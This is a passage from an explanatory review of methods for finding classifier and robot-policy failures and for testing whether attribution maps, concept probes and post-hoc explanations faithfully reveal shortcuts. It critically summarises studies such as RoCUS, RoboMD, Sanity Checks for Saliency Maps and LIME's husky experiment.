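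Another experiment involved a deployment shift from photographs of house numbers to handwritten digits. A classifier adapted to the handwritten digits was right on 71% of them, and an unadapted one on 61%. Among pictures sampled for high confidence, however, the adapted classifier was right on 72% and the unadapted one on 80%. The researchers took this as a sign that adaptation had made the classifier overconfident. They labelled only 100 pictures for each classifier, so the 8-point difference is not much larger than its standard error of about 6 points.

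### Attribution maps on sampled pictures

A sampled picture shows an error but may not show what caused it. Booth and colleagues therefore computed attribution maps for some of their CLEVR scenes with SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of a picture. In a scene of cubes and cylinders, the classifier was 97.1% confident that there was one sphere. The map highlighted a small red cylinder. When the researchers removed the cylinder, the confidence fell to 0.1%.

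Another scene contained three cylinders and two spheres, but the classifier was 93.5% confident that it contained one cube. The map highlighted a shiny red cylinder. The researchers removed each object in turn, and removing this cylinder lowered the confidence most, to 29.0%.

SmoothGrad failed to identify the object that caused the classifier's error in a scene containing cones. Its map mainly highlighted a red cone and a blue cylinder, but removing either one did not change the classifier's output. A grey cone that the map had barely highlighted caused the error. Because a program had rendered the scene, the researchers could test the explanation by deleting objects, which is much harder with a photograph. With only five objects in a scene, one could also skip the map and delete each object in turn.

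### Robot controllers in simulation

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2020), in *RoCUS*, applied the idea to robot controllers, which output movements rather than classes. The engineer chooses a measurable behaviour, such as the length of a path or its distance from obstacles. The engineer also supplies a distribution π(*t*) of the tasks *t* that the robot is likely to meet. For a path τ and a target value *b*\* of the behaviour, RoCUS samples from

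p(*t*, τ | *b̂* = *b*\*) ∝ p(*b̂* = *b*\* | *t*, τ) · p(τ | *t*) · π(*t*),

where *b̂* is the measured behaviour with some noise added, as in Bayes-TrEx.

Zhou and colleagues include π(*t*) because they want representative situations instead of extreme ones. A self-driving car might swerve worst when it meets a farm animal at 60 mph, but knowing this is of little use to a team whose cars will only drive in New York City. The team would learn more from a milder swerve at low speed when a pedestrian steps towards the car.

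RoCUS was tested on two simulated tasks. In one, a point-like robot crosses an arena with irregular obstacles. In the other, an arm with seven joints reaches for a target on either side of a table, under a T-shaped divider. Each task had three controllers: a learned network, a planner that builds a path from random samples, and a steering formula that pulls the robot towards its target and deflects it around obstacles. The network was trained by imitation for navigation and by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) for the arm.

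| Task and target behaviour | Controller | What the samples showed | Researchers' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, nearly straight path | Learned network | Paths mostly to the left and very close to obstacles | Chance effects in the data or training; example paths that hugged obstacles |
| Navigation, nearly straight path | Planner | An open diagonal corridor | It tries straight connections first |
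| Navigation, nearly straight path | Steering formula | Obstacles at both ends of the corridor | It keeps steering around an obstacle after passing it |
| Arm, short hand movement | Learned network | Targets on both sides | It learned efficient movements for both |
| Arm, short hand movement | Planner | Strong left–right asymmetry | Only some targets on the left allow a direct movement of the joints |
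| Arm, hand ends close to target | Steering formula | Targets on the left only | The forearm or elbow catches on the divider |

The navigation network is close to a classifier because it chooses one of 100 headings from the robot's position and 16 distance readings. Its bias toward the left persisted when the researchers restarted the sampling many times, so it was not an accident of one random walk. Because the network's design treats left and right alike, they attributed the bias to the data or the training. Their smoothing of the example paths had also brought the paths close to obstacles, and a robot with imprecise motors could collide if it copied them.

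The researchers used the results to improve one controller, the arm's steering formula. It had reached its target in fewer than 15% of runs, although the same formula succeeded every time when it moved the hand without the rest of the arm. Because the controller had succeeded only on the left, they enlarged the safety margin around the divider from 7–10 cm to 20 cm. They report a drastic improvement and show successes on both sides, but give no new success rate.

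This repair does not show that RoCUS can anticipate a failure, because the researchers already knew that the controller usually failed. They might also have found the pattern more simply by running the controller on 200 random targets and plotting the targets of the successful runs. Up to 30 runs would have succeeded, all with targets on the left. RoCUS has a clearer advantage when the behaviour of interest is rare, since random runs would then contain few examples. Each search took one to three hours on an ordinary computer with a graphics card.

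### Searching with a reward for failure

A search can also look for failures regardless of how likely the conditions are. *RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) uses reinforcement learning to train a program to find conditions in which a robot arm's policy fails, such as a different table colour, lighting or object. Physical trials are slow and can be dangerous, so the program searches a learned map of conditions instead of running the robot.

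To build the map, the researchers run the policy under a limited set of conditions and record whether it succeeds. A neural network converts the images and a short text description of each run into a point with 512 coordinates. Its training places runs with the same outcome close together and runs with different outcomes far apart. The search program then moves between points, and each point counts as a success or failure according to the nearest recorded run. Its reward is

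*R* = *K*<sub>f</sub>/(1 + *d*) − 5*n* for a failure, and *R* = −*K*<sub>s</sub>/(*h*(1 + *d*)) for a success,

where *K*<sub>f</sub> and *K*<sub>s</sub> are constants, *d* grows with the distance from recorded runs, *n* counts immediate repetitions of the same choice, and *h* is the maximum length of the search. The program therefore earns most by finding failures near known runs without returning to the same one.

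In simulation, Sagar and colleagues gave RoboMD pairs of conditions, one leading to success and one to failure, and tested whether it ranked the failure as riskier. It was right 81% of the time on average across three tasks. The best vision-language model, GPT-4o with five worked examples, was right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. But RoboMD had much more information, because it had learned from many recorded runs of the policy. On 21 conditions it had not been trained on, its accuracy ranged from 61% to 80% across four tasks.

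The evidence from a physical robot is limited. RoboMD correctly ranked four objects by how likely a real arm was to fail with them, but only one of them, a piece of bread, was new to RoboMD. A random guess would put the bread in the right place in the ranking a quarter of the time.

In simulation, retraining a cube-lifting policy on the failures that RoboMD ranked highest (1.3 GB of data) improved it from 68% to 93%. Retraining on all known failures (9.0 GB) improved it only to 85%.

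RoboMD has no equivalent of π(*t*), and some points on its map may represent physically impossible conditions. People choose the conditions for the recorded runs, partly from experience of what tends to go wrong. The search can extend to conditions similar to the ones they chose, but it has no basis for recognising a failure unlike any in those runs.

### Predicting failures from edited photographs

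*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) provides much more evidence from real robots. The researchers edit photographs from a robot's ordinary work to show a new condition. Given an instruction such as "add a person near the table", a generative image model makes four versions, and a vision-language model then picks the best one or rejects them all.

The policy never acts on the edited images. The researchers pass each image through it and compare its internal activations with those for ordinary images. An image counts as an anomaly if its distance from its nearest neighbours among them exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that the share of anomalies among ordinary images equals the policy's usual failure rate, and then predict

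success rate in the new condition = 1 − share of edited images that are anomalies.

For a policy that normally succeeds 65% of the time, the threshold is set so that 35% of ordinary images count as anomalies. If 90% of images with a higher table count as anomalies, the predicted success rate with that table is 10%.

The researchers tested the predictions in more than 500 trials with a real robot arm, using two grasping policies and 12 conditions, including coloured lights, coloured table surfaces, added objects, a person standing nearby and a change in table height. Both policies normally succeeded about 65% of the time. The method predicted that a change in table height would harm one policy much more than a person nearby would. In the trials, changing the height by a few centimetres cut that policy's success to about 10%, while the person made almost no difference.

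| | Hybrid policy | Standard policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, predicted and real success | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average error of the predicted success rate | 10 points | 19 points |

Majumdar and colleagues consider errors of this size roughly comparable to the noise in success rates measured from about 20 trials. If the true success rate is 50%, noise from 20 trials alone produces an average error of about 9 points, which could explain most of the hybrid policy's 10-point error but not the 19-point error.

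They then collected about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the hybrid policy was predicted to do worst. After retraining, success rose by a factor of two to seven in those conditions, and by a factor of two to five under other lights and table colours. The experiment did not include a policy retrained on the same amount of data from randomly chosen conditions, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing the conditions well. Random selection had accounted for most of HUDD's improvement.

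Retraining also changes which failures remain. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) tracks how the mix of remaining failures changes as a robot system improves. A team searching for revealing inputs would need to search again after each repair.

### What the searches can miss

A generator or simulator can only reveal failures it can represent. If a simulator contains only upright pedestrians, sampling from it will never produce a collision like the one in San Francisco. Generators learned from data may also leave out rare kinds of pictures. Booth and colleagues used generators with only five input numbers for MNIST, and say their method is limited to short inputs like these. A generator of warehouse camera images would probably need many more numbers.

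Image editing also has limits. In the experiments by Majumdar and colleagues, edits to the lighting left the shadows unchanged, and an added object could have different shapes in the two camera views. Edits can't show a change that the camera can't see, such as a heavier object in the same packaging. The researchers also chose the 12 conditions themselves, so the method ranked conditions they already suspected.

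The realism of a sample also depends on the generator. If a team trains the generator on pictures it has collected, likely samples will resemble those pictures, but not necessarily what the robot will see at work. The generator may produce scenes that never occur in the warehouse and have almost no chance of producing some that are common there. Zhou and colleagues let engineers specify a different distribution of tasks for deployment, but the engineers must know or guess how conditions will change.

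The samples also don't show how often a failure happens. The random walk uses only the ratio of two values, so the overall probability of the target behaviour cancels out and the program never computes it. An engineer may receive 500 convincing examples whether the failure affects one picture in a hundred or one in ten million. Measuring the frequency requires separate trials.

A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. The classifier may not have the fault, the generator may be unable to produce inputs that reveal it, or the walk may not have reached those inputs in time. Booth and colleagues warn that people might trust a classifier too much after a search finds nothing wrong.

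## How can one check that an explanation describes the classifier?

Booth and colleagues deleted objects from a computer-rendered scene and found that an attribution map was misleading. Engineers who work with photographs or force readings can often judge a map only by whether it looks right to them.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it looks sensible to a person, but it may still not be faithful to what the network uses. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes how early research judged attribution methods by whether they highlighted what people consider important. If a map highlights the object but the network uses something else, a person who expects the network to use the object will accept the false map because of confirmation bias. A map can also highlight something else when the network does use the object, and a person can't detect that error from the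 map alone.

People can also reject a faithful map because it looks odd. In the example of the mats, a faithful map would highlight the background instead of the gripper. An engineer who dismissed it as noise would discard the evidence of the shortcut.

Some researchers make the comparison more systematic by checking whether high scores fall inside a box people have drawn around the object. This measures plausibility more precisely but still doesn't measure faithfulness. Zhou makes a similar point about SmoothGrad. Its developers presented it as an improvement because its maps are less noisy and easier to read, but nobody had established that a correct map should be smooth.

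Deletion tests, such as the one Polak used on the slipping fingertip, don't depend on human opinion, but they may fail when one feature can replace another. Suppose a classifier outputs "slipping" if either of two sensors detects movement, and both do. Deleting one reading leaves the output unchanged, so whichever reading is deleted first appears useless. Retraining the classifier without a feature has a similar weakness. If the new classifier reaches the same accuracy with another feature, the test wrongly suggests that the old classifier didn't rely on the removed one.

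### Random weights and random labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether a saliency map depends on what a network has learned. One replaces the trained weights with random numbers and recomputes the map. If the map stays the same, it can't be describing anything the network learned.

The other test uses a second network, trained on the same pictures with their labels shuffled. Because the labels are now unrelated to the pictures, the network can only memorise them. It was right on more than 95% of the training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones. If its maps resemble those of the network trained on the correct labels, the maps don't depend on the relationship between pictures and labels.

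The researchers tested Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and smaller networks that classify digits and clothing. They randomised Inception v3's weights in 17 steps, starting at the output, and compared the explanation map after each step with the original map.

| Method | How it computes a score | Map after randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Rate at which the class score changes with the pixel | Changes |
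| Grad-CAM | Weighted sum of the last convolutional maps | Changes |
| Gradient × input | Gradient times the pixel's value | Signs change, outline remains |
| Integrated Gradients | Average gradient on the way from a blank picture to the real one, times the pixel's difference from blank | Signs change, outline remains |
| Guided Backprop | Gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Hardly changes |
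| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM times Guided Backprop | Hardly changes |

Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed. An engineer debugging a classifier with either method would see almost the same map whatever the classifier had learned. Shuffling the labels somewhat changed the Guided Backprop maps, but they still marked most of the digit as relevant, so they would probably have looked convincing.

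Adebayo and colleagues traced this behaviour to edges. Consider a small network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over a grey picture, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient of its output *l* at pixel (*i*, *j*) is

∂*l*/∂*x*<sub>ij</sub> = Σ<sub>k,m</sub> *a*<sub>i+k,j+m</sub> *w*<sub>km</sub>,

where *w* contains the filter's nine weights and *a* is 1 where the filter's result was positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform part of the picture, the pattern of ones and zeros is the same around every pixel, so every pixel gets the same score. Near an edge the pattern differs and the scores stand out, even if the weights are random. The maps can therefore resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions and involves no classifier at all.

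Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients are harder to judge. In one example, a bird remained recognisable in the map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. The correlation between the old and new scores fell to zero almost immediately, but it stayed high when they ignored the signs. Much of this happens because the methods multiply by pixel values. A black pixel has the value zero, so its score is zero whatever the weights are, and in a picture of a white digit on a black background, only the digit's pixels can have nonzero scores. Such a map is defensible, since a black pixel adds nothing compared with an all-black picture. But the outline comes from the picture, so only the signs and sizes of the scores can show what the network learned.

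This affects the clustering methods too. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that one version of layer-wise relevance propagation gives the same scores as gradient × input in ReLU networks without bias terms. Both SpRAy and HUDD cluster such heatmaps, so their clusters may partly reflect which pictures look alike. This objection doesn't apply to the horse classifier's use of the copyright tag, because Lapuschkin and colleagues cut out the tag and pasted it elsewhere.

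Other researchers have repeated and extended the tests. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods it examined that don't modify the gradients respond to random weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the tests to networks that locate objects. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reported that its maps changed greatly when the weights changed, and said this suggests that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

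Passing both tests does not show that an explanation is correct. A method that scrambled the network's weights into a meaningless pattern would also pass, because it would produce a new map for every set of weights. Grad-CAM passes both tests, yet Draelos and Carin proved that it can highlight places that contributed nothing to the output. Mitsioni and colleagues had a good reason to prefer Grad-CAM to Guided Backprop for their cutting robot, but the tests couldn't confirm that Grad-CAM's heatmaps were correct.

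### Planting the right answer

A stricter test needs a classifier whose reliance on some feature is already known. Yang (2019) built a dataset and models for this purpose in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* and found that some methods were more likely than others to mark unimportant features as important. Zhou disputes the benchmark's assumption that a foreground object should score highly if it correlates with the label, because a network that can classify every picture from the background need not use the object.

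Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, closed this loophole by making every other cue useless. As Zhou describes in his thesis, they collected 1,200 photographs of each of eight bird species, including pairs that are hard to tell apart, such as the common tern and Forster's tern. For each pair, they gave every photograph one of two new labels at random, with equal probability. They then added a mark, such as a watermark, to only the pictures with one of the labels. Nothing about the birds predicts the new labels, so a network that ignores the mark is right half the time on average, and a network that scores above 95% must be using the mark.

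The researchers used five kinds of mark: a watermark, a blurred border, a darkened centre, a stripe with shifted colours and a stripe of noise. They scored each map by the share of its attribution that fell on the marked region *F*,

Attr% = Σ<sub>i∈F</sub> |*s*<sub>i</sub>| / Σ<sub>i</sub> |*s*<sub>i</sub>|,

where *s*<sub>i</sub> is the score of pixel *i*. *F* includes every place where the mark could have appeared, and they used the same region for unmarked pictures, because a network can correctly choose a label from the absence of a watermark.

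They trained 100 networks, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. For these networks nearly all the attribution should have fallen on *F*, but none of the five methods (Gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with 69% of its attribution on regions that covered 40% of the picture on average. A random map would have scored 40%. Gradient and Grad-CAM fell short even though they pass the randomisation tests. The maps also tended to show the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so they could mislead an engineer about why the network chose the unmarked class.

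SHAP's scores were still about 3.3 times as dense inside the region as outside, which might be enough for an engineer to notice. The target of 100% may also be slightly too strict. High accuracy shows that the network decides by the mark, but its confidence could vary a little with the bird, and a faithful map would show this. It is unclear how much of the missing 31% this explains.

In another 100 runs, the researchers varied the mark's visibility but not its region. The watermark's font size ranged from 7 to 15 pixels, for example, and the noise replaced between 2% and 10% of the pixels in its stripe. If a network relies on a faint mark, the map should show it as clearly as a strong one. SHAP detected watermarks more easily as they became more visible, while the other combinations of method and mark showed no consistent trend. No method reliably detected barely visible marks. Zhou considers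 this a serious weakness, because people need explanations most for artefacts that they can't easily see.

The maps also failed to reflect how the networks changed during training. As a network's accuracy rose above 50%, it had to rely more on the mark, but only SHAP on watermarks showed a steady increase in attribution. In another experiment, the researchers kept each original label with probability *r* instead of tossing a fair coin, so the birds again helped predict the label. Under the Shapley rule for sharing credit, the mark should then receive at least 1.5 − *r* of the total credit in a perfect classifier, or 70% when *r* is 0.8. SHAP's scores for watermarks fell as *r* rose, as the rule allows, but its scores for other marks did not follow this pattern, even though SHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values.

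Tests on text gave mixed results. The researchers labelled beer reviews at random and changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. A network with an attention mechanism, which gives each word a weight, classified over 97% of the reviews correctly, but the articles received only 8.6% of its attention, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the words. Rationale models, which select some words and then classify the review from those alone, did much better and mostly selected as many articles as their limits allowed. But when the researchers made the articles informative in only one half of each review, these models sometimes selected articles from the other half too.

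Zhou recommends a "dry run" before explaining the real classifier. A team with 10,000 grasp pictures could relabel them by coin toss, add a small sticker to the pictures labelled "slips", train a network on them and check whether the map highlights the sticker. This takes one training run and no robot time. The sticker should resemble the faults the team is worried about, since a method that highlights a bright square may still miss a faint reflection.

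### A limit on what attribution scores can reveal

Even a correctly computed score may not answer an engineer's question. The papers on the simulated hand contradict each other about whether more effort in one finger joint helps a grasp or harms it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that, in general, the sign of the SHAP value can't settle this.

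Their result covers attribution methods with two properties. A method is complete if the scores for an input *x* add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of baseline inputs:

Σ<sub>j</sub> φ<sub>j</sub> = *f*(*x*) − E[*f*(*X*)].

An explanation method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each use a single feature, the method gives each feature the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

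As a hypothetical example, two classifiers each estimate the chance that a grasp will hold from grip force alone, and the baseline is a force of 2 newtons.

| Grip force | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 N (baseline) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 N | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 5 N (this grasp) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 6 N | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Any complete method must give the force a score of 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 in both cases. But squeezing slightly harder than 5 newtons raises A's estimate and lowers B's. The score measures the difference from a distant baseline, whereas the engineer wants to know the effect of small changes in force. A score of zero is also ambiguous, because a classifier can give the same output at the baseline and at 5 newtons and still be very sensitive to such changes.

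The theorem generalises this example. Someone looks at the scores and decides between two hypotheses about how the output changes when feature *j* moves within a distance δ of its current value, such as "it rises" and "it falls". Let the sensitivity be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models in which the output falls, and the specificity the same for models in which it rises. Then

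specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and no way of interpreting the scores improves on this trade-off. The same limit applies to deciding whether the model responds to a feature at all, which an engineer needs to know about a suspected shortcut.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that some of the baseline lies outside the range in question. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size can. For any score and any nearby behaviour, Bilodeau and colleagues can then construct a model that has both. Decision trees produce steps instead of slopes, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover the trees and forests trained on the simulated hand. However, A and B could just as well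 be step functions with the same values.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and training might never produce a model like B. Experiments with ten networks trained on each of eight datasets tested how much this matters. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing, both at choosing which way to change a feature and at detecting whether the output depended on it. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables of measurements, but on images every method was comparable to guessing. The image result is less damaging for an engineer's purposes, because each feature was a single pixel and an engineer is more likely to ask about a whole object, such as a mat.

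The result leaves several ways to answer such questions. For a linear model, most attribution methods identify the right weights. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient gives the right answer for a sufficiently small change in one feature. For larger changes, one can run the model many times. They obtained their correct answers by trying 20 values of a feature around its current one. With the 18 measurements of the simulated hand, this takes 360 runs of the classifier per grasp, which is little work for a computer. A camera image has far too many combinations of pixels to try them all, so an attribution map might still help in choosing which region to change first.

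### Concept directions that track something else

Concept methods look for a direction in the network's activations that corresponds to a property such as "transparent", instead of working with single pixels. Researchers usually collect pictures with and without the property and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate their activations. The probe finds a direction **v** and an offset *b* such that **z** · **v** + *b* is positive when the activations **z** come from a picture with the property. Researchers often treat high accuracy on new pictures as evidence that **v** represents the concept.

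Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed in *Probing the Probes* how misleading a probe's accuracy can be. Using ResNet-50, they trained a probe for each of 148 kinds of object, with 50 pictures containing the object and 50 without it. They then collected the pictures that each probe had wrongly classified as containing its object. For horses, for example, they trained a second probe to separate these mistakes from other pictures without horses, so the second probe never saw a horse during training.

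On real pictures with and without the objects, these second probes were right 74% of the time on average, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. Cues that only accompany or resemble the object were therefore enough to achieve about three quarters of the ordinary probes' advantage over guessing. The ordinary and second probes' directions for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

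Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on spurious correlations. Some errors may instead come from relevant features. For example, a probe could mistake a cow for a horse because of its legs and body, which are part of what makes a horse recognisable. Either way, a probe's accuracy doesn't show what its direction represents. If a robotics team photographed most of its transparent objects on one bench, its "transparent" direction might represent the bench. The team could then find that the grasp classifier is sensitive to this direction and wrongly conclude that it is sensitive to transparency.

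A classifier can also be sensitive to a concept without needing it, as *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) points out. A stronger check is to erase the concept from the activations and see whether the output changes. Erasing one concept at a time can miss concepts the classifier uses, because another may be enough to keep the output the same, as with deleting one of two sensor readings. Canizales and colleagues therefore search for the smallest sets of concepts whose removal changes the output, and for the smallest sets that preserve it when all other concepts are erased. In practice, erasing one concept can weaken or strengthen others. The method also depends on the accuracy of the concept directions, so if the "transparent" direction actually represents the bench, erasing it tests the effect of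 the bench.

### When a robot's attribution map looks wrong

Attribution maps are harder to judge by eye when a robot combines several cameras with other sensors. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation*, computed these maps not for classifiers but for policies that had learned manipulation tasks from human demonstrations. They report that the maps do not always match the parts of the scene that people consider critical, but they give only a few examples and no count.

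In one example, a simulated arm picks up a square nut and places it over a peg, with one camera facing the scene and another on the wrist. As the arm reaches for the nut, the front camera's map highlights the area around the gripper and nut, while the wrist camera's map highlights only the nut's handle. Once the arm lifts the nut, the highlighted area moves away from it. During insertion, the front camera's map highlights neither the nut nor the peg, but the wrist camera's map highlights the peg and the hole.

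Zhuang and colleagues suggest that this happens because the policy also receives the arm's own position, earlier observations and a second view. Once the gripper has closed on the nut, for instance, the policy may not need to see it. A policy without access to earlier observations produced maps that were easier for people to interpret, which supports this explanation. But the policy might also be using a shortcut, or the map might be wrong. In addition, the researchers computed the maps by tracing back the features that the image-processing part of the policy produces, not the robot's actions, and later parts of the policy may ignore some of those features.

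The maps did help with training. The researchers blended unrelated pictures into the training images, mostly in areas with low scores. In simulations with new backgrounds or distracting objects, success rates fell by 14 percentage points for policies trained this way and by 24 for policies trained on evenly blended images. On a real arm, they fell by 5 and 18 points. This suggests that the high-scoring areas contained much of what the tasks required. The results are weaker evidence that the maps described what the policies were already using, because blending pictures into the other areas during training teaches a policy to rely on the high-scoring ones.

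A direct check would be to paint over the nut and peg in the front camera's image during insertion and leave the wrist camera's image unchanged. If the policy's commands stay the same, the front camera's map correctly omitted them, however odd it looked. If the commands change, the map omitted something the policy was using.

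## Can explanations reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected?

An engineer who paints over a peg to check an attribution map already suspects that the peg matters. Nobody suspects the mats, so a useful explanation would have to draw attention to them unprompted. Researchers usually test whether explanations can do this by planting a shortcut in a classifier and seeing whether other people notice it.

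### Huskies, wolves and snow

The success usually cited comes from the paper that introduced LIME, *Why Should I Trust You?*, in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked the 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when the bottom of the picture showed snow or a light background, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. The researchers made the classifier bad on purpose, to test whether people could find out what was wrong with it.

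The 27 participants were graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's outputs, eight of them correct. The classifier had mislabeled a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

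| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, but the test was easier than an engineer's usual task. Twelve students thought of the snow without any explanation, and the two errors may have revealed it to them. In the mats example, only 2% of the held-out pictures break the pattern, so ten pictures drawn at random would include two such exceptions less than 2% of the time. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some students may have thought of the snow simply because they had a second chance to answer.

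### A shortcut made of words

Another experiment in the same paper used a shortcut that nobody had planted. 20 Newsgroups is a standard collection of messages from online discussion groups. A classifier can often tell its messages about Christianity from those about atheism by their headers or their authors' names. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one classifier on the original messages and another on a version from which people had removed many of these cues. On held-out messages, the first was right 94.0% of the time and the second 88.6%. On web pages about the two subjects, the second did better, with 69.0% against 57.3%.

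Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning then saw explanations from both classifiers side by side and chose the one they expected to work better in the real world. Each worker saw at most six messages, with at most six important words highlighted in each. The workers were good at picking the cleaned classifier, even though it scored lower on the held-out test. They did better when an algorithm chose a varied set of messages than when the messages were chosen at random.

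In a further test, workers saw explanations from only the worse classifier and marked words to delete before retraining. Three rounds took just under 11 minutes, and the resulting classifiers did much better on the web pages.

This is better evidence than the husky example. Ribeiro and colleagues report that many researchers had published classifiers for this data without realising that the classifiers would not generalise. In an earlier study by Groce and colleagues, participants looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same data and still missed the problem.

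Unsuspected shortcuts are easier to spot in text classifiers than in image classifiers. An explanation of a text classifier is a list of words, and anyone can see that an author's name has nothing to do with theology. A heatmap only shows where in the image the classifier looked. If it highlights a mat, the engineer still has to work out whether the classifier used the mat's colour, its texture or a shadow on it.

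The paper also includes simulations in which an artificial user marks every misleading feature that appears in an explanation as untrustworthy. This user recognises such features by design, so the simulations don't show whether real people would.

### Planted tags, stripes and blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. They used classifiers that sorted X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development, X-rays of knees into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of dogs into ten breeds. They planted a shortcut by adding a hospital tag or vertical stripes to the training images of a single class, or by blurring the backgrounds of those images.

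They then checked that each classifier had really learned the shortcut. For a planted signal *c* and the class *j* that it accompanied in training, the spurious score is

SC = P( *f*(*x* + *c*) = *j* | *f*(*x*) ≠ *j* ),

where *x* is a picture without the signal and *x* + *c* is the same picture with the signal added. If a classifier assigns 1,000 untagged X-rays to other stages, and adding the tag moves 900 of them to "pre-puberty", its score is 0.9. The researchers counted a classifier as reliant if its score for a signal was above 0.85. They counted it as normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

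Three measures describe how useful an explanation would be:

- The known-signal measure takes a reliant classifier and a picture with the signal, and compares the explanation with a correct one that highlights only the signal. High similarity is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure uses pictures without the signal, and compares the explanations from a reliant and a normal classifier. High similarity is bad, because a person who has only ordinary pictures would get no warning.
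- The false-alarm measure makes the same comparison on pictures with the signal. High similarity is again bad, because the explanation may suggest a fault in a classifier that ignores the signal.

The researchers measured the similarity of attribution maps with SSIM, a standard index of how alike two images look. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. The results for the hand X-rays were as follows.

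| Signal and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

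All four methods highlighted the tag when it was in the picture, but none reliably highlighted the blur. Guided Backprop had the best score for the tag but the worst for false alarms. Its maps resemble an edge detector's, so it may highlight a tag's sharp edges whether or not the classifier uses the tag. With the other methods too, a highlighted tag is only weak evidence of a shortcut, because maps from normal classifiers on tagged X-rays scored 0.46 to 0.61 for similarity to a map that highlights only the tag.

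The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning when the signal is unknown. But three of the methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the paper's own scale, so classifiers that relied on the signal did produce different maps of ordinary X-rays than normal classifiers did. Maps from two normal classifiers trained from different random seeds might differ just as much, but the published tables do not include that comparison. In any case, an engineer usually has one classifier and no sound version of it to compare with.

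### Concepts and training examples

The same researchers tested TCAV, a concept method, on the hand X-rays. The concepts were anatomical regions that a radiologist had marked, such as the wrist and the finger joints. When the researchers added "tag" or "stripe" as a concept, TCAV detected the classifier's reliance on it. TCAV did not detect reliance on blur, even when they tested for blur. When they used only the anatomical concepts, they found no significant difference between classifiers that relied on a shortcut and normal ones. By the same logic, a team that tests its grasp classifier only for "transparent" and "shiny" would learn nothing about the mats.

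Some methods find concepts automatically by cutting pictures into segments and grouping them. This would remove the need to name the shortcut, but Adebayo and colleagues found that the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tried. It did not work for the stripes and the blur, which have no outline of their own.

They also ranked training pictures by their influence on a single output. When the output was for a tagged X-ray, the most influential pictures were more often tagged if the classifier relied on the tag. To see this, someone has to choose a tagged X-ray and then notice what the top pictures have in common. A common quality check for such rankings is the share of top pictures that belong to the same class as the explained one. That share rose when the classifier relied on the signal, so the check could increase a user's confidence in a defective classifier.

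### What 200 people made of the explanations

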